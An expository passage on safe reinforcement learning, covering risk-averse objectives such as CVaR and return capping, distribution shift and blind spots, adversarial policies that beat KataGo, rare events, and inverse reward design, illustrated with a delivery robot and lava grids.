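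Whether people consider a gamble alone or as one of many can change whether they accept it. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse a single toss but would be more willing to accept a hundred, which together have only about a 7% chance of losing money. Combining gambles reduces risk only if the player can keep playing after a loss. For the delivery robot, considering a hundred trips instead of one favours caution, because a destroyed robot cannot make up its losses.

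People's attitudes to risk do not determine which framing to use. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, a Global Priorities Institute talk abstract on the same problem, notes that people tend to have inconsistent attitudes to small and large stakes. Expected utility theory rules out this inconsistency but does not identify which attitude needs to change.

### Putting risk aversion into the utility function

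Some theorists argue that none of this calls for a new objective. If people dislike large losses, the designer should give those losses a lower utility and keep maximising average utility. According to well-known arguments, anyone who follows a few plausible rules of consistent choice must maximise expected utility. On this view, the mistake in the delivery example is treating points as utilities.

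Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to treat values and attitudes to risk separately. Suppose two people both choose a mediocre restaurant that takes bookings over a fashionable one that doesn't. Kate prefers the fashionable restaurant but doesn't want to risk finding it full. Tate dislikes its food. A single utility for each option can describe both choices equally well. But if a table at the fashionable restaurant becomes guaranteed, Kate will want it and Tate won't, so an assistant has to know why each person made their choice.

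The Allais choices are the other difficulty. Buchak's own theory handles them by giving better results less weight than their probability. Her working example starts with the value of the worst result, then adds each improvement multiplied by the square of the chance of getting it. A coin flip that wins 200 or loses 100 averages 50, but scores −100 + 0.25 × 300, or −25. Suppose that $5 million is worth twice as much to someone as $1 million. The sure million then scores 1 against 0.99 for the gamble, and the 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.020 against 0.012 for the 11% chance of $1 million. Most people choose the higher-scoring option in both cases. Defenders of expected utility can reply that these common choices are a mistake, or that receiving nothing feels worse to someone who turned down a sure million.

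In reinforcement learning, the usual way to put risk aversion into utility is the exponential function. The agent maximises the average of $-e^{-\beta R}$, where $R$ is the return and a larger β means more caution. In points, a gamble is then worth the same as a certain return of

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta R}\right]$$

For β close to 0 this is nearly the mean, and for very large β it is nearly the worst possible return. One trip on the direct route is worth 88.6 points at β = 0.01 and 46 at β = 0.1. The safe route is better once β exceeds about 0.045. This threshold depends on the scale of the reward, so if the designer multiplied every reward by ten, β would have to be ten times smaller to produce the same choices.

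### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is easier to interpret. It is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, for example the worst 5%. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, define it through the value at risk, which is the return at the boundary of that fraction:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \text{VaR}_x(R)\,dx$$

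The integral adds up the returns from the worst to the boundary, and dividing by α turns the sum into an average. When α = 1, this average covers every outcome and equals the ordinary mean.

The worst 5% of the delivery robot's direct trips are the 1% that earn nothing and another 4% that earn 90 points, so they average 72. The safe route earns 80, so it is the better choice. Over the worst 10% of trips, the direct route averages 81 and is better. In general, the direct route's CVaR over the worst fraction α of trips is 90 × (1 − 0.01/α) when α is at least 1%, and the two routes tie when α is 9%.

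A person has to choose the risk level. The odds and rewards are the same at 5% and at 10%, so no amount of training data can show which level is right. That person may be the robot's owner, the developer or a regulator, depending on who should decide about the risk.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as one outcome. If each outcome is a working life of 100 trips, the safe route is better than always going direct at every level of α, because even its mean outcome is better. An engineer who applies CVaR to single trips with α = 10% may believe the robot is cautious, although it will take the direct route every day until it is lost.

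### Limits on cost and on the chance of failure

Constraints limit danger separately instead of changing the reward the designer specified. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a common training method for keeping expected cost, the measure of danger, within a fixed limit. The method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is comfortably within it. The designer chooses the acceptable amount of danger and the algorithm searches for λ, whereas with an ordinary penalty the designer has to guess the weight and then see how much danger results.

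Suppose the owner accepts a 0.5% chance of losing the robot on one trip. With a penalty of 910 points per lost robot, the two routes score the same on average. The best policy within the limit picks between them at random with equal odds and earns an average of 84.55 points. Randomising is sometimes unavoidable under such constraints, but it may not be what the owner intended, because every robot that goes through the crowd still faces the full 1% risk.

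To limit the probability of failure, a designer can set the cost to 1 when the agent enters a failure state and 0 otherwise, so that the expected total cost equals the chance of ever failing. Kushwaha and colleagues note that discounting turns this total into a discounted probability, which can be very misleading. Suppose a robot that always takes the direct route has a 1% chance of being destroyed on each trip, and each trip counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Its discounted failure probability is 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 9%. The policy would satisfy a limit of 10%, even though the robot will almost certainly be destroyed eventually. A limit on the chance of failure should therefore use undiscounted costs over a stated period.

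Training can also limit the CVaR of the cost, which caps the average damage across the worst 5% of runs. This controls rare, severe accidents better than a limit on the mean, but it usually needs special algorithms because the standard methods for constrained problems rely on simple averages.

### Learning the whole spread of returns

An agent that stores only the mean return of each action cannot calculate a CVaR. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full distribution of possible returns. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) builds on a version in which the network outputs a list of numbers for each action, ordered from the worst returns to the best, with each number representing an equal share of the probability. After each move, the algorithm discounts the numbers for the next state, adds the reward it has just received, and shifts the old estimates towards the results.

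An uneven error penalty moves each estimate toward its assigned percentile of the returns. For the 10th percentile, the penalty for being too high is nine times the penalty for being too low by the same amount, so the estimate settles where about 10% of returns lie below it. The average of the lowest few estimates approximates the CVaR.

The list has to be long enough to include the danger. With 20 numbers, each covers 5% of the probability, and the lowest is an estimate of the return at the middle of its share, the 2.5th percentile. On the direct route that return is 90, because only 1% of trips end in the robot's destruction. All 20 numbers would be 90, and the agent would miss the risk. With 100 numbers, the lowest would be 0.

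### Why CVaR training wastes data

A direct way to train for CVaR is to run the policy many times, keep only the worst runs, and adjust the policy to improve them. Mead and colleagues point out that with α = 5%, the algorithm throws away 95% of its data. The discarded data includes the most successful runs, from which the algorithm could have learned what works, a problem researchers call blindness to success. Early in training, the worst runs may all be equally bad, so the algorithm can't learn from them how to improve.

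Return capping keeps every run but reduces any return above a cap to the cap. The agent then maximises the average of the capped returns. Mead and colleagues prove that this gives a policy with the best possible CVaR if the cap equals the value at risk of such a policy.

The delivery robot shows why. With α = 5%, the best policy takes the safe route and its value at risk is 80, so the cap is 80. This lowers the direct route's average to 0.99 × 80, or 79.2, which is below the safe route's average. With α = 10%, the best policy takes the direct route and the cap is 90, so the direct route keeps its full average of 89.1 and beats the safe route. The cap removes the reward for exceeding it, but an improvement from 0 to 80 still counts in full.

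In practice nobody knows the correct cap in advance, so the algorithm estimates it from recent runs, adjusts it gradually, and keeps it at or above a minimum that the designer chooses.

In one test, an agent started with 16 tokens and placed six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. The standard CVaR method learned to bet nothing, although other policies would have earned more even in the worst 20% of runs. Return capping found a better policy. In a maze where the shortest path led through a zone that was sometimes guarded, all six training runs with return capping learned the longer, safer path. A stronger version of the standard method, based on proximal policy optimisation, learned the safer path in two of six runs, while one settled on the guarded path and three never reached the goal.

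The method is sensitive to the minimum cap in some tasks. In the mazes, the theoretically correct value worked worst, probably because the agents settled on the short path before discovering the safe one. In a simulated moon landing, the designers had to train an ordinary policy first to find a usable minimum.

Another remedy, from Moghimi and Ku, is to give part of the weight to the ordinary mean. In a windy version of the landing task, an agent trained to maximise only its average over the worst 20% of outcomes (the CVaR) scored −13.5 points on that measure and averaged 22 points overall. An agent trained on an equal mixture of the CVaR and the mean scored −2.9 and 32. It did better even on the measure the first agent was trained to maximise, although results varied so much between the five training runs that the exact difference means little.

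### Why a good plan may not look good later

A policy with the best CVaR at the start can appear wrong halfway through. Suppose that on half of all days the delivery robot also receives a bonus of 1,000 points, regardless of its route or what happens to it. The owner wants the best average over the worst 5% of days.

The worst 5% of all days are days without a bonus, and they make up the worst 10% of no-bonus days. Before anyone knows whether there will be a bonus, the best plan for a no-bonus day is therefore the direct route, which averages 81 over that worst 10%, against 80 for the safe route. But if the robot learns that there is no bonus and recalculates using the worst 5% of no-bonus days, the direct route averages 72. The robot then switches to the safe route, even though the crowd, the routes and the owner's chosen level have not changed.

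This is called time inconsistency. Moghimi and Ku give an example in which an agent starts with α = 40% and then reaches one of two states. To stay consistent with its original plan, it has to use α = 50% in the first state and α = 25% in the second, because the first contains more than its share of the worst outcomes.

The usual solution is to let the agent observe both its ordinary state and how much reward it has already collected. It can then work out whether a further loss would put the whole run among the worst. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that several earlier methods split CVaR into separate steps in a way that later work showed does not lead to the best policy. They also report that many distributional methods reapply a fixed risk level at every step, and learn policies that are optimal neither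 for the risk of the whole run nor for risk measured step by step.

Muni and colleagues also track the reward collected so far, but they spread the learning signal over the whole run instead of leaving it until the end. Their algorithm finds policies for all levels of α at once, so an owner could compare the policies before choosing one.

Measuring risk properly at each step keeps an agent consistent with itself, but the resulting number no longer describes the worst 5% of complete runs, and the policies are often too cautious. With exponential utility, the agent in the bonus example can choose the best route for each kind of day separately, and those choices remain best once it knows which kind of day it is. Moghimi and Ku cite a proof that, within a broad class of risk measures, only the exponential family has this property, with the mean and the worst case as its two extremes. Designers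 must therefore choose between a measure that is consistent over time and one that can be read directly as the average of the worst 5%.

### Dangers that the data leave out

All these methods work with the outcomes in the agent's model or training data, and a rare danger may be missing from both. If the robot trains on batches of 100 direct trips, more than a third of the batches will contain no attack. If an accident happens once in 10,000 trips, even a batch of 1,000 will usually contain none, and the worst 5% of the batch will then be good trips.

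Longer training can solve that problem if the simulator includes the danger. Moghimi and Ku present risk aversion as a way to deal with aleatoric risk, meaning chance in the environment. If the designers never thought of hostile people in the crowd, every simulated trip on the direct route earns 90 points. The route's CVaR is then 90 at every level, so an agent that looks only at the worst outcome it has seen will take it as confidently as one that maximises the mean. To avoid the crowd, the agent would need a different kind of caution, which is pessimism about situations it does not know.

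## Changes between training and use that break a policy

Agents meet unfamiliar situations all the time, and most differ from training only in small ways. Someone moves an obstacle, mounts the camera a little higher or waxes the floor. Whether such a change breaks a policy depends largely on what the policy could ignore in training without losing reward.

### New levels and starting states

A policy that memorises a separate answer for each training level can score as well as one that learns a general rule, as with the fixed sequence of moves on the lava grid. When there are only a few training levels, the separate answers are often easier to learn, but they don't help on a new level. A policy can also keep its skills on a new level but pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

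In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much less often a simulated robot arm succeeds in new scenes when it has to pick up a named object and put it on another. They started with a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It had learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, and they trained it further by reinforcement. After this extra training in a single scene, it succeeded in 94% of attempts in that scene and 53% in scenes with other objects and backgrounds, up from only about 10% before the extra training, so much of the skill carried over. Less carried over for a policy trained in three hand-built scenes, which succeeded in 97% of attempts in those scenes and 36% across 100 computer-generated ones.

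### Altered observations and blind spots

Moving a camera changes nearly every pixel of the image but doesn't change the task. Training a network from one angle doesn't teach it which features stay the same from another. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) reports this problem in robot policies trained on fixed data. Policies trained on data from 100 environments succeeded 27% of the time from new camera angles. With 10,000 environments, the success rate rose to 43%, and doubling the number of altered versions of each training state raised it to 48%.

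More data doesn't help if the agent's observations leave out the fact that matters. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) describes a car trained in a simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. The car's internal description of the scene has no feature that separates an ambulance from a large white car, so on a real road it keeps driving when it should pull over for an ambulance. The paper defines a blind spot as a part of the world where the agent makes unexpected errors because training and reality don't match.

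The car can make this mistake with full confidence. It encountered many large white vehicles in training, and driving on was right every time. Methods that measure the agent's uncertainty can miss the danger because the ambulance looks familiar.

Retraining the same policy on real roads would not solve the problem either. Suppose one in a thousand large white vehicles is an ambulance. An agent that cannot tell them apart has to treat them all alike, and always pulling over is better than never pulling over only if blocking an ambulance is more than 999 times as bad as stopping needlessly.

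Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead use human feedback to predict where the agent's blind spots are, so that it can ask for help there. A person either demonstrates the task or watches the agent and corrects it. The feedback is contradictory because the agent can't tell a car from an ambulance, so the same observation is labelled safe in one case and unsafe in the other. The method therefore estimates how noisy the labels are before learning from them. In two simulated games, it predicted blind spots better than simpler methods did. It works only if the danger correlates with something the agent can observe, such as the vehicle's size.

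### Altered dynamics

A policy can recognise its situation correctly and still fail because its actions no longer have their usual effect. This happens when the floor beside the lava is slippery, or when a robot arm with a weakened motor stops short of the cup.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested agents by making some of their actions unavailable during play. The agents had learned several small games, including versions of Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, by playing against themselves. An attacking program chose which actions to remove. It was 2.2 times as effective as random removal in a version with 50 game states and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531. The attack worked by removing choices at important decisions that came up often. The agents did not recover with longer training.

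Engineers can make differences between a simulated robot and a real one much less harmful by controlling them. Choi and colleagues made sure that their simulated and real arms could both reach most target positions accurately, and varied the lighting, the camera position and the robot's starting pose during training. One of their policies succeeded in 79.8% of attempts across 100 simulated scenes and in 75% of 120 attempts on a real robot. In 18% of the real attempts it made an execution error, such as a poor grasp or a dropped object. The real and simulated scenes differed, so the small gap between the two success rates only roughly measures how much the change of dynamics reduced the policy's success.

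### Drift

A policy's own mistakes can also lead it into situations it didn't encounter in training. Suppose a robot follows a familiar path for 100 steps and has a 1% chance of straying at each step. If it could always return at once, it would spend about one step off the path on average. If it had never practised returning and stayed lost after its first mistake, it would spend an average of 37 steps off the path, even with the same error rate while on it.

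Policies that learn by imitation are especially vulnerable to changes between training and use, because a competent demonstrator seldom gets into trouble and so seldom shows how to get out of it. Similarly, when Ramakrishnan and colleagues used demonstrations to look for an agent's blind spots, the demonstrations sometimes did not reveal important errors that the agent would make.

Reinforcement learning reduces the problem, since the agent trains on the states its own actions lead to. But the agent learns to recover only from mistakes it makes in training. If the environment changes, it may make different mistakes, and each can take it further from the states it trained on. This may have happened to Leike and colleagues' agents at the relocated lava bridge.

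### Opponents who play in unfamiliar ways

A policy's environment also includes other agents, and some of them look for its weaknesses. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, plays far better than any human and learned mainly by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

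These attackers lose to human amateurs, but they beat KataGo with a strategy called the cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. Human experts learned to use the attack without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already started adding hand-written cyclic positions to the program's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat the attacker. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in the usual convolutional networks. Convolutional networks build up their view of the board from small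 neighbourhoods, while a vision transformer compares distant parts directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The amount of search in the table measures how far the defended program looks ahead before each move, and 64 is already enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

| Defence | Games won by newly trained attackers |
|---|---|
| Extra training on cyclic positions | 91% at a search of 512, with a new kind of attack; 56% against a later version at 65,536, with a cyclic attack |
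| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% at a search of 512; 42% by a different attacker at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% at a search of 65,536 |

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker won 81% of its games against the program trained in nine rounds, but only 4% when the program searched 4,096 positions. But the attacker had used less than 5% of the computing power that went into training that program. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power, but a variation on the attack then works, even where a human would see almost no difference.

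*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. In games that started from positions already containing a ring, the original attacker beat this network 24% of the time, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. The test didn't include an attacker trained against the new network, so it shows that the network recognises known rings better but doesn't establish a robust defence.

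More recent work on other games has had similar results. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares ways of training agents for a card game with hidden cards. The agents that still played fixed, varied opponents in almost 60% of their late training games did best against all four outside opponents, including two language models. But they finished near the bottom in a playoff among the trained agents. In the fighting game Street Fighter, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training methods with two competing players generally produced policies that were harder to exploit than those from single-player training. A newly trained opponent still learned to beat every one of them more than half the time, and human players could win fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

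*GARIP* (2026) tested self-play methods on 11-by-11 Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Newly trained opponents beat the agents from every method in 89% to 96% of games. The agents used no search, and the paper attributes the losses to a learner too weak for the game, so the result is weaker evidence about strong programs than the Go results are.

### Events too rare to learn from

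KataGo is weak against rings partly because they are rare in self-play, which gives it too little data to learn them well, as its developer explained in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work on Go defences. Rings also take a huge number of forms, differing in their size, the room inside them and the state of the groups around them. Lessons from ordinary fights between groups don't seem to carry over to rings, and each attacker finds one of many gaps in what KataGo has learned.

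The same problem affects any rare event. If something happens once in 100,000 episodes, the chance that it never occurs in 100,000 training episodes is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

If an event occurs in about one of every 100,000 episodes, a developer would need to run about 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But a fleet of 1,000 robots that each complete 100 episodes a day would encounter it about once a day.

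A few examples in training may not be enough either. The non-cyclic attack that won 91% of games depends on the superko rule, which forbids a player from repeating an earlier board position. KataGo's network receives information about moves that this rule forbids, but the exact version of the rule matters in far fewer than one position in a hundred. According to the developer, changing the rule doesn't change the network's predictions in the attacked positions. The network had probably learned that a certain exchange of stones is harmless, which is almost always true, and applied that lesson in the rare case where the rule makes the exchange disastrous.

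Developers can make a rare event common in training by starting episodes from it, as KataGo's developer did with the rings, but only if they already know about the event.

### How training can remove caution

A sensible agent that didn't know whether there was lava ahead would stop and look. Unfortunately, training can teach an agent to stop looking. Suppose the goal is worth 1 point, stepping into lava costs 1 point, and looking first costs 0.05. Looking always reveals any lava, and the agent can then walk around it at no further cost. After many episodes on the same levels, the agent has memorised where the lava is:

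| | Go straight | Look first |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised level | 1 | 0.95 |
| New level, 10% chance of lava on the planned route | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.95 |

Looking first is better whenever the chance of lava is above 2.5%. Early in training, the agent makes mistakes more often than that, so looking raises its score. Once it has memorized the levels, looking only loses it 0.05 points per episode, and further training removes the habit. The agent therefore doesn't look when it reaches a new level, where looking would be worth 0.15 points.

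A heavier penalty for lava makes no difference once the agent has memorised the levels. If the penalty were 100 points instead of 1, going straight would have an expected return of −9.1 on the new level, but on the memorised levels it would still earn 1, compared with 0.95 for the alternative. Training for the worst 5% of outcomes doesn't help either, because every outcome on a memorised level is good.

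More levels help if the agent cannot memorise them all. Suppose it follows one rule everywhere and faces a 10% chance of lava on each level it has not memorised. Going straight has the higher average return only if it has memorised more than three quarters of the levels. If it can recognise which levels it has memorised, the best policy is to go straight on those and look first on the rest.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) give the general theory in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. In their example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right place. The robot learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reading the map is the best policy there. In a new zoo, it may read the map correctly only 80% of the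 time, so peeking would be better.

The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot has seen too few maps to know how to read every new one, so the otters' location is in effect hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the state. Here the hidden part is which of many possible worlds the agent is in. At the start of each episode, one world is drawn at random from all those consistent with the training data, with probability proportional to its plausibility.

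If $\mathcal{M}$ stands for a possible world and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\mid \mathcal{D}\right]$$

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected return averaged over the possible worlds equals its expected return in use, provided that the initial assumptions about which worlds are likely were correct. An ordinary algorithm instead finds the policy that would be best if the training levels were the whole world. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such a policy can be arbitrarily worse than the one with the highest average return.

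The best policy under this uncertainty may choose an action that would be wrong in every possible world if the agent knew which world it was in. Looking first is such an action, since an agent that knew the level would walk the right way without looking.

The best policy also generally needs memory, so that it can learn from what happens during the episode. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with pictures of clothes. The agent guesses what a picture shows, loses 1 point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. A standard deep Q-learning agent learned one fixed answer per picture. When that answer was wrong on a new picture, the agent repeated it for the rest of the episode. An agent that ruled out each wrong answer scored as well in training and better on new pictures.

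Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a picture shows a shirt and gives the other 10% to a coat. If it rules out each answer that proves wrong, it makes 0.1 wrong guesses on average. If it always says "shirt" and the episode allows 50 guesses, it averages 5. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1, so it says "shirt" three times out of four and makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average. Adding the same amount of randomness for every picture is not a reliable substitute, because the right amount depends on how unsure the agent is about each one.

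Realistic tasks have too many possible worlds for anyone to calculate the best policy exactly, so Ghosh and colleagues propose a practical method called LEEP. It trains four policies on different but overlapping samples of the levels and penalises each policy for differing from the combination of all four. They tested it on four video games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. With 200 training levels, LEEP did better than PPO on new levels in three games and about equally well in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's return on new levels fell during training to below that of the random policy it had started from, a decline that LEEP avoided.

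The theory covers new examples only if they are of a kind found in the worlds the agent considers possible. If none of those worlds contain ambulances, the best policy for the epistemic POMDP takes no precautions against ambulances.

### An early test with lava grids and CoinRun

In 2019, Kenton and colleagues asked whether a few simple additions could prevent catastrophes on new levels when agents had trained on only a small number of levels. The agents had already encountered the danger in training and only had to avoid it on the new levels.

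On the five-by-five lava grids, the agent either saw the whole map or uncovered it through a three-by-three window as it moved. The baseline was a deep Q-network (DQN), the neural-network version of Q-learning. Kenton and colleagues trained it for a million episodes on sets of up to 1,000 grids. They compared it with several modified versions:

- an ensemble of nine networks that started from different random values, with the agent acting on their average estimate or on a majority vote
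- a blocking classifier, which is a second network that predicts whether an action will lead straight into the lava
- a combination of the ensemble average and the classifier
- dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one feature

The blocking classifier learned from every action in training, each labelled by whether the agent had entered the lava. In use, it blocked any action it classified as too dangerous, and the agent tried its next-best action. If it blocked every action, the episode ended.

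The plain DQN still entered the lava on some new grids, even with 1,000 grids in training. Most of the modified versions did so less often, including with very few training grids. In one situation, one of the nine networks gave its highest value to a step into the lava, but the average of all nine favoured a safe move. The blocking classifier also reduced catastrophes. But with more than 100 training grids, the agent that used it reached the goal less often than the plain DQN, probably because false alarms ended some episodes too early.

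The second test used a simplified version of CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps over lava to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 5 points, and falling into the lava or running out of time lost 5. Kenton and colleagues trained five PPO agents for each training set size (10, 25, 50 and 200 levels) and combined each group of five by averaging or by majority vote. Neither method significantly reduced catastrophes compared with a single agent, apart from a slight improvement with 10 levels. Dropout did worse than the single agent.

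"Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning" suggests that blocking classifiers and voting may help less in CoinRun than on the grid because mistakes take longer to have an effect. On the grid, the agent enters the lava immediately after the wrong action. In CoinRun, a jump can take about five steps to land, and the agent can't change direction in the air. A classifier that blocks only the last action before the lava would therefore intervene too late to change where the agent lands. The paper also suggests that if the agents vote again at every step, the result can mix parts of different plans, such as one agent's run-up and another's jump.

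Kenton and colleagues then tested whether the five agents could at least predict a catastrophe in time to call a person. Each agent estimated the value of the current situation, and an alarm score combined the mean of the five estimates, μ, with their standard deviation, σ, which measures how much they disagree:

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$$

The weights α and β determine how much each part counts, and the system requests help when the score crosses a threshold. A useful score catches many catastrophes with few false alarms. On 1,000 new levels, disagreement clearly improved the predictions when the agents had trained on only 10 levels and the catastrophe was one step away. Disagreement helped less with more training levels or when predicting a catastrophe within ten steps, which was much harder in general.

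This timing limits the practical value of the result. One step before landing in the lava, the character is already in the air, and a person who took over could do no more than the agent. A useful warning would have to come before the jump, when the score was less reliable.

### Whether more varied training closes the gap

Developers could instead train agents on more levels. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, in which agents in similar grids generalised perfectly after training on 10,000 levels. At the time, few developers could build 10,000 realistic scenes by hand. Software can now generate scenes from a written description, and developers often start from large networks that already have some general skill.

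Choi and colleagues used such software for their robot arm. They increased the number of training scenes while keeping the total amount of computing power fixed:

| Training scenes | Success in training scenes | Success in unseen generated scenes | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% | 41.1 |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.4% | 14.6 |
| 25 | 84.3% | 77.6% | 6.7 |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% | 2.6 |

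The gap almost disappeared, but about a third of the reduction came from worse performance in the training scenes. The policy practiced less in each scene as the number of scenes grew, and more computing power might have prevented some of that loss. The gap stayed wider for objects from other sources. With 50 training scenes, it was still 17 points for objects made by a different generator. For scans of real household items, the smallest gap that Choi and colleagues highlight was about 22 points, with 25 training scenes.

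In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) studied what kind of variety matters by training a similar robot model to pick up objects in simulated homes, using between 1 and 144 combinations of object and scene. Training on a single combination made the robot better at that task but often worse at picking up other objects. With many combinations, the success rate rose by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and up to 39 points for new objects.

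Varying one feature of the training tasks helped the robot most with changes in that feature. Training in sixteen scenes with the same object helped it cope with new scenes but hardly helped with new objects. Training on different objects, each in one scene, helped with both. The robot also did better with new objects that resembled familiar ones, such as a knife after practice with a spatula.

The large gains depended on a critic, a network that learns to estimate the value of each action. Imitating the robot's own successful attempts gave much smaller gains. But even with a critic, more training could hurt performance. After 144 combinations, the method with the highest overall success picked up unfamiliar wine bottles only 12% of the time, well below the original model. Another method, which left the original model unchanged and used the critic to choose among 32 suggested actions, succeeded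 44% of the time.

Both robot studies measure success rates, in which a dropped glass and an attempt that runs out of time both count as failures. The results therefore show that the robots fail less often in new scenes, but not whether the remaining failures are harmless.

For language models, the number of training environments can matter less than how much they differ. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) trained a small model on reasoning tasks whose answers a program can check. Training on 50 environments raised its average score from 49.2 to 50.2, and training on 300 raised it only to 50.4. Joining environments together, so that one task could become a step in another, raised the score to 50.8 with the original 50 and 51.9 with all 300.

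Variety can also help when the amount of data stays the same or falls. *CUA-Gym* (2026) reports a modest gain for agents that operate a computer when their 3,000 recorded examples came from 80 environments instead of 10. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 artificial coding problems of four kinds did better on mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real contest problems.

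The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained in tens of thousands of environments from more than 20 domains. Its developers added noise to the training because real tools and websites are unreliable, and they report strong performance in randomly generated environments. They still had to choose which kinds of noise to add, just as the designers of a driving simulator can include ambulances only if they think of them.

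## Rewards and learned goals that fit only the training situations

Designers who leave ambulances out of a simulator can just as easily leave a danger out of the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot has to cross lawns and dirt paths to reach a target. Her reward favours short routes and penalises grass, but it has no penalty for lava because she doesn't expect any. When there is lava on the shortest route, the robot drives into it. Its planning works correctly, since this is the best route under Alice's reward.

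### Treating the reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about the reward Alice intended. She chose the written reward because it led to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind, so it is good evidence about grass and dirt but no evidence about lava.

The robot describes each route ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of cells of each terrain. A reward is a list of weights, one per feature, and a route earns the sum of its features times their weights. The robot first works out how it would behave in the training environment under the weights Alice wrote, $\tilde w$. It then considers many candidates for her true weights, $w^*$, and assumes that she was more likely to write $\tilde w$ if the resulting behaviour scores well under $w^*$:

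$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

The average is over the routes the robot would take in training. A larger β means Alice is better at designing rewards. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, then gives each candidate a probability.

Suppose Alice could write only two rewards, one that sends the robot around a lawn and one that sends it across, and β is 3. She writes the first reward with a probability of 95% if going around is truly worth 1 point more to her, and 5% if crossing is worth 1 point more. Seeing the first reward therefore multiplies the odds that she dislikes grass by about 20. The odds that she dislikes lava don't change, because no training route touches lava and she would have been equally likely to write this reward whether she hated lava or loved it.

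An exact calculation is impractical because it requires solving a new planning problem for every other reward Alice might have written, to find how well that reward would have worked. The method therefore either compares her reward with a random sample of alternatives or treats the training behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times.

### Planning when several rewards are possible

Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself make a robot cautious. Suppose reaching the target is worth 1 point, the short route crosses one cell of lava, and the long route crosses one cell of grass, which subtracts 0.2 points. The robot assigns equal probability to a cell of lava being worth −5, 0 or +5 points. These values average 0, so the short route is worth 1 point on average and the long route 0.8. A robot that maximises the average reward therefore takes the short route through the lava.

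Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of possible rewards and judge each route by the reward that gives it the lowest score. The short route then scores −4, and the robot takes the long one. The robot can use one worst reward for the whole route or pick the worst reward separately at each step. Picking it at each step worked better in their tests, because the sample then needs only one bad weight for each terrain, and those weights can come from different rewards.

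"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test map. A robot that took the written reward literally entered the lava much more often than one that used inverse reward design. In another version, two sensors always agreed in training, but on the test map one sensor's readings for lava resembled the target and the other's resembled grass. The robot that took the reward literally could mistake lava for the target, while the one that used inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors recognised.

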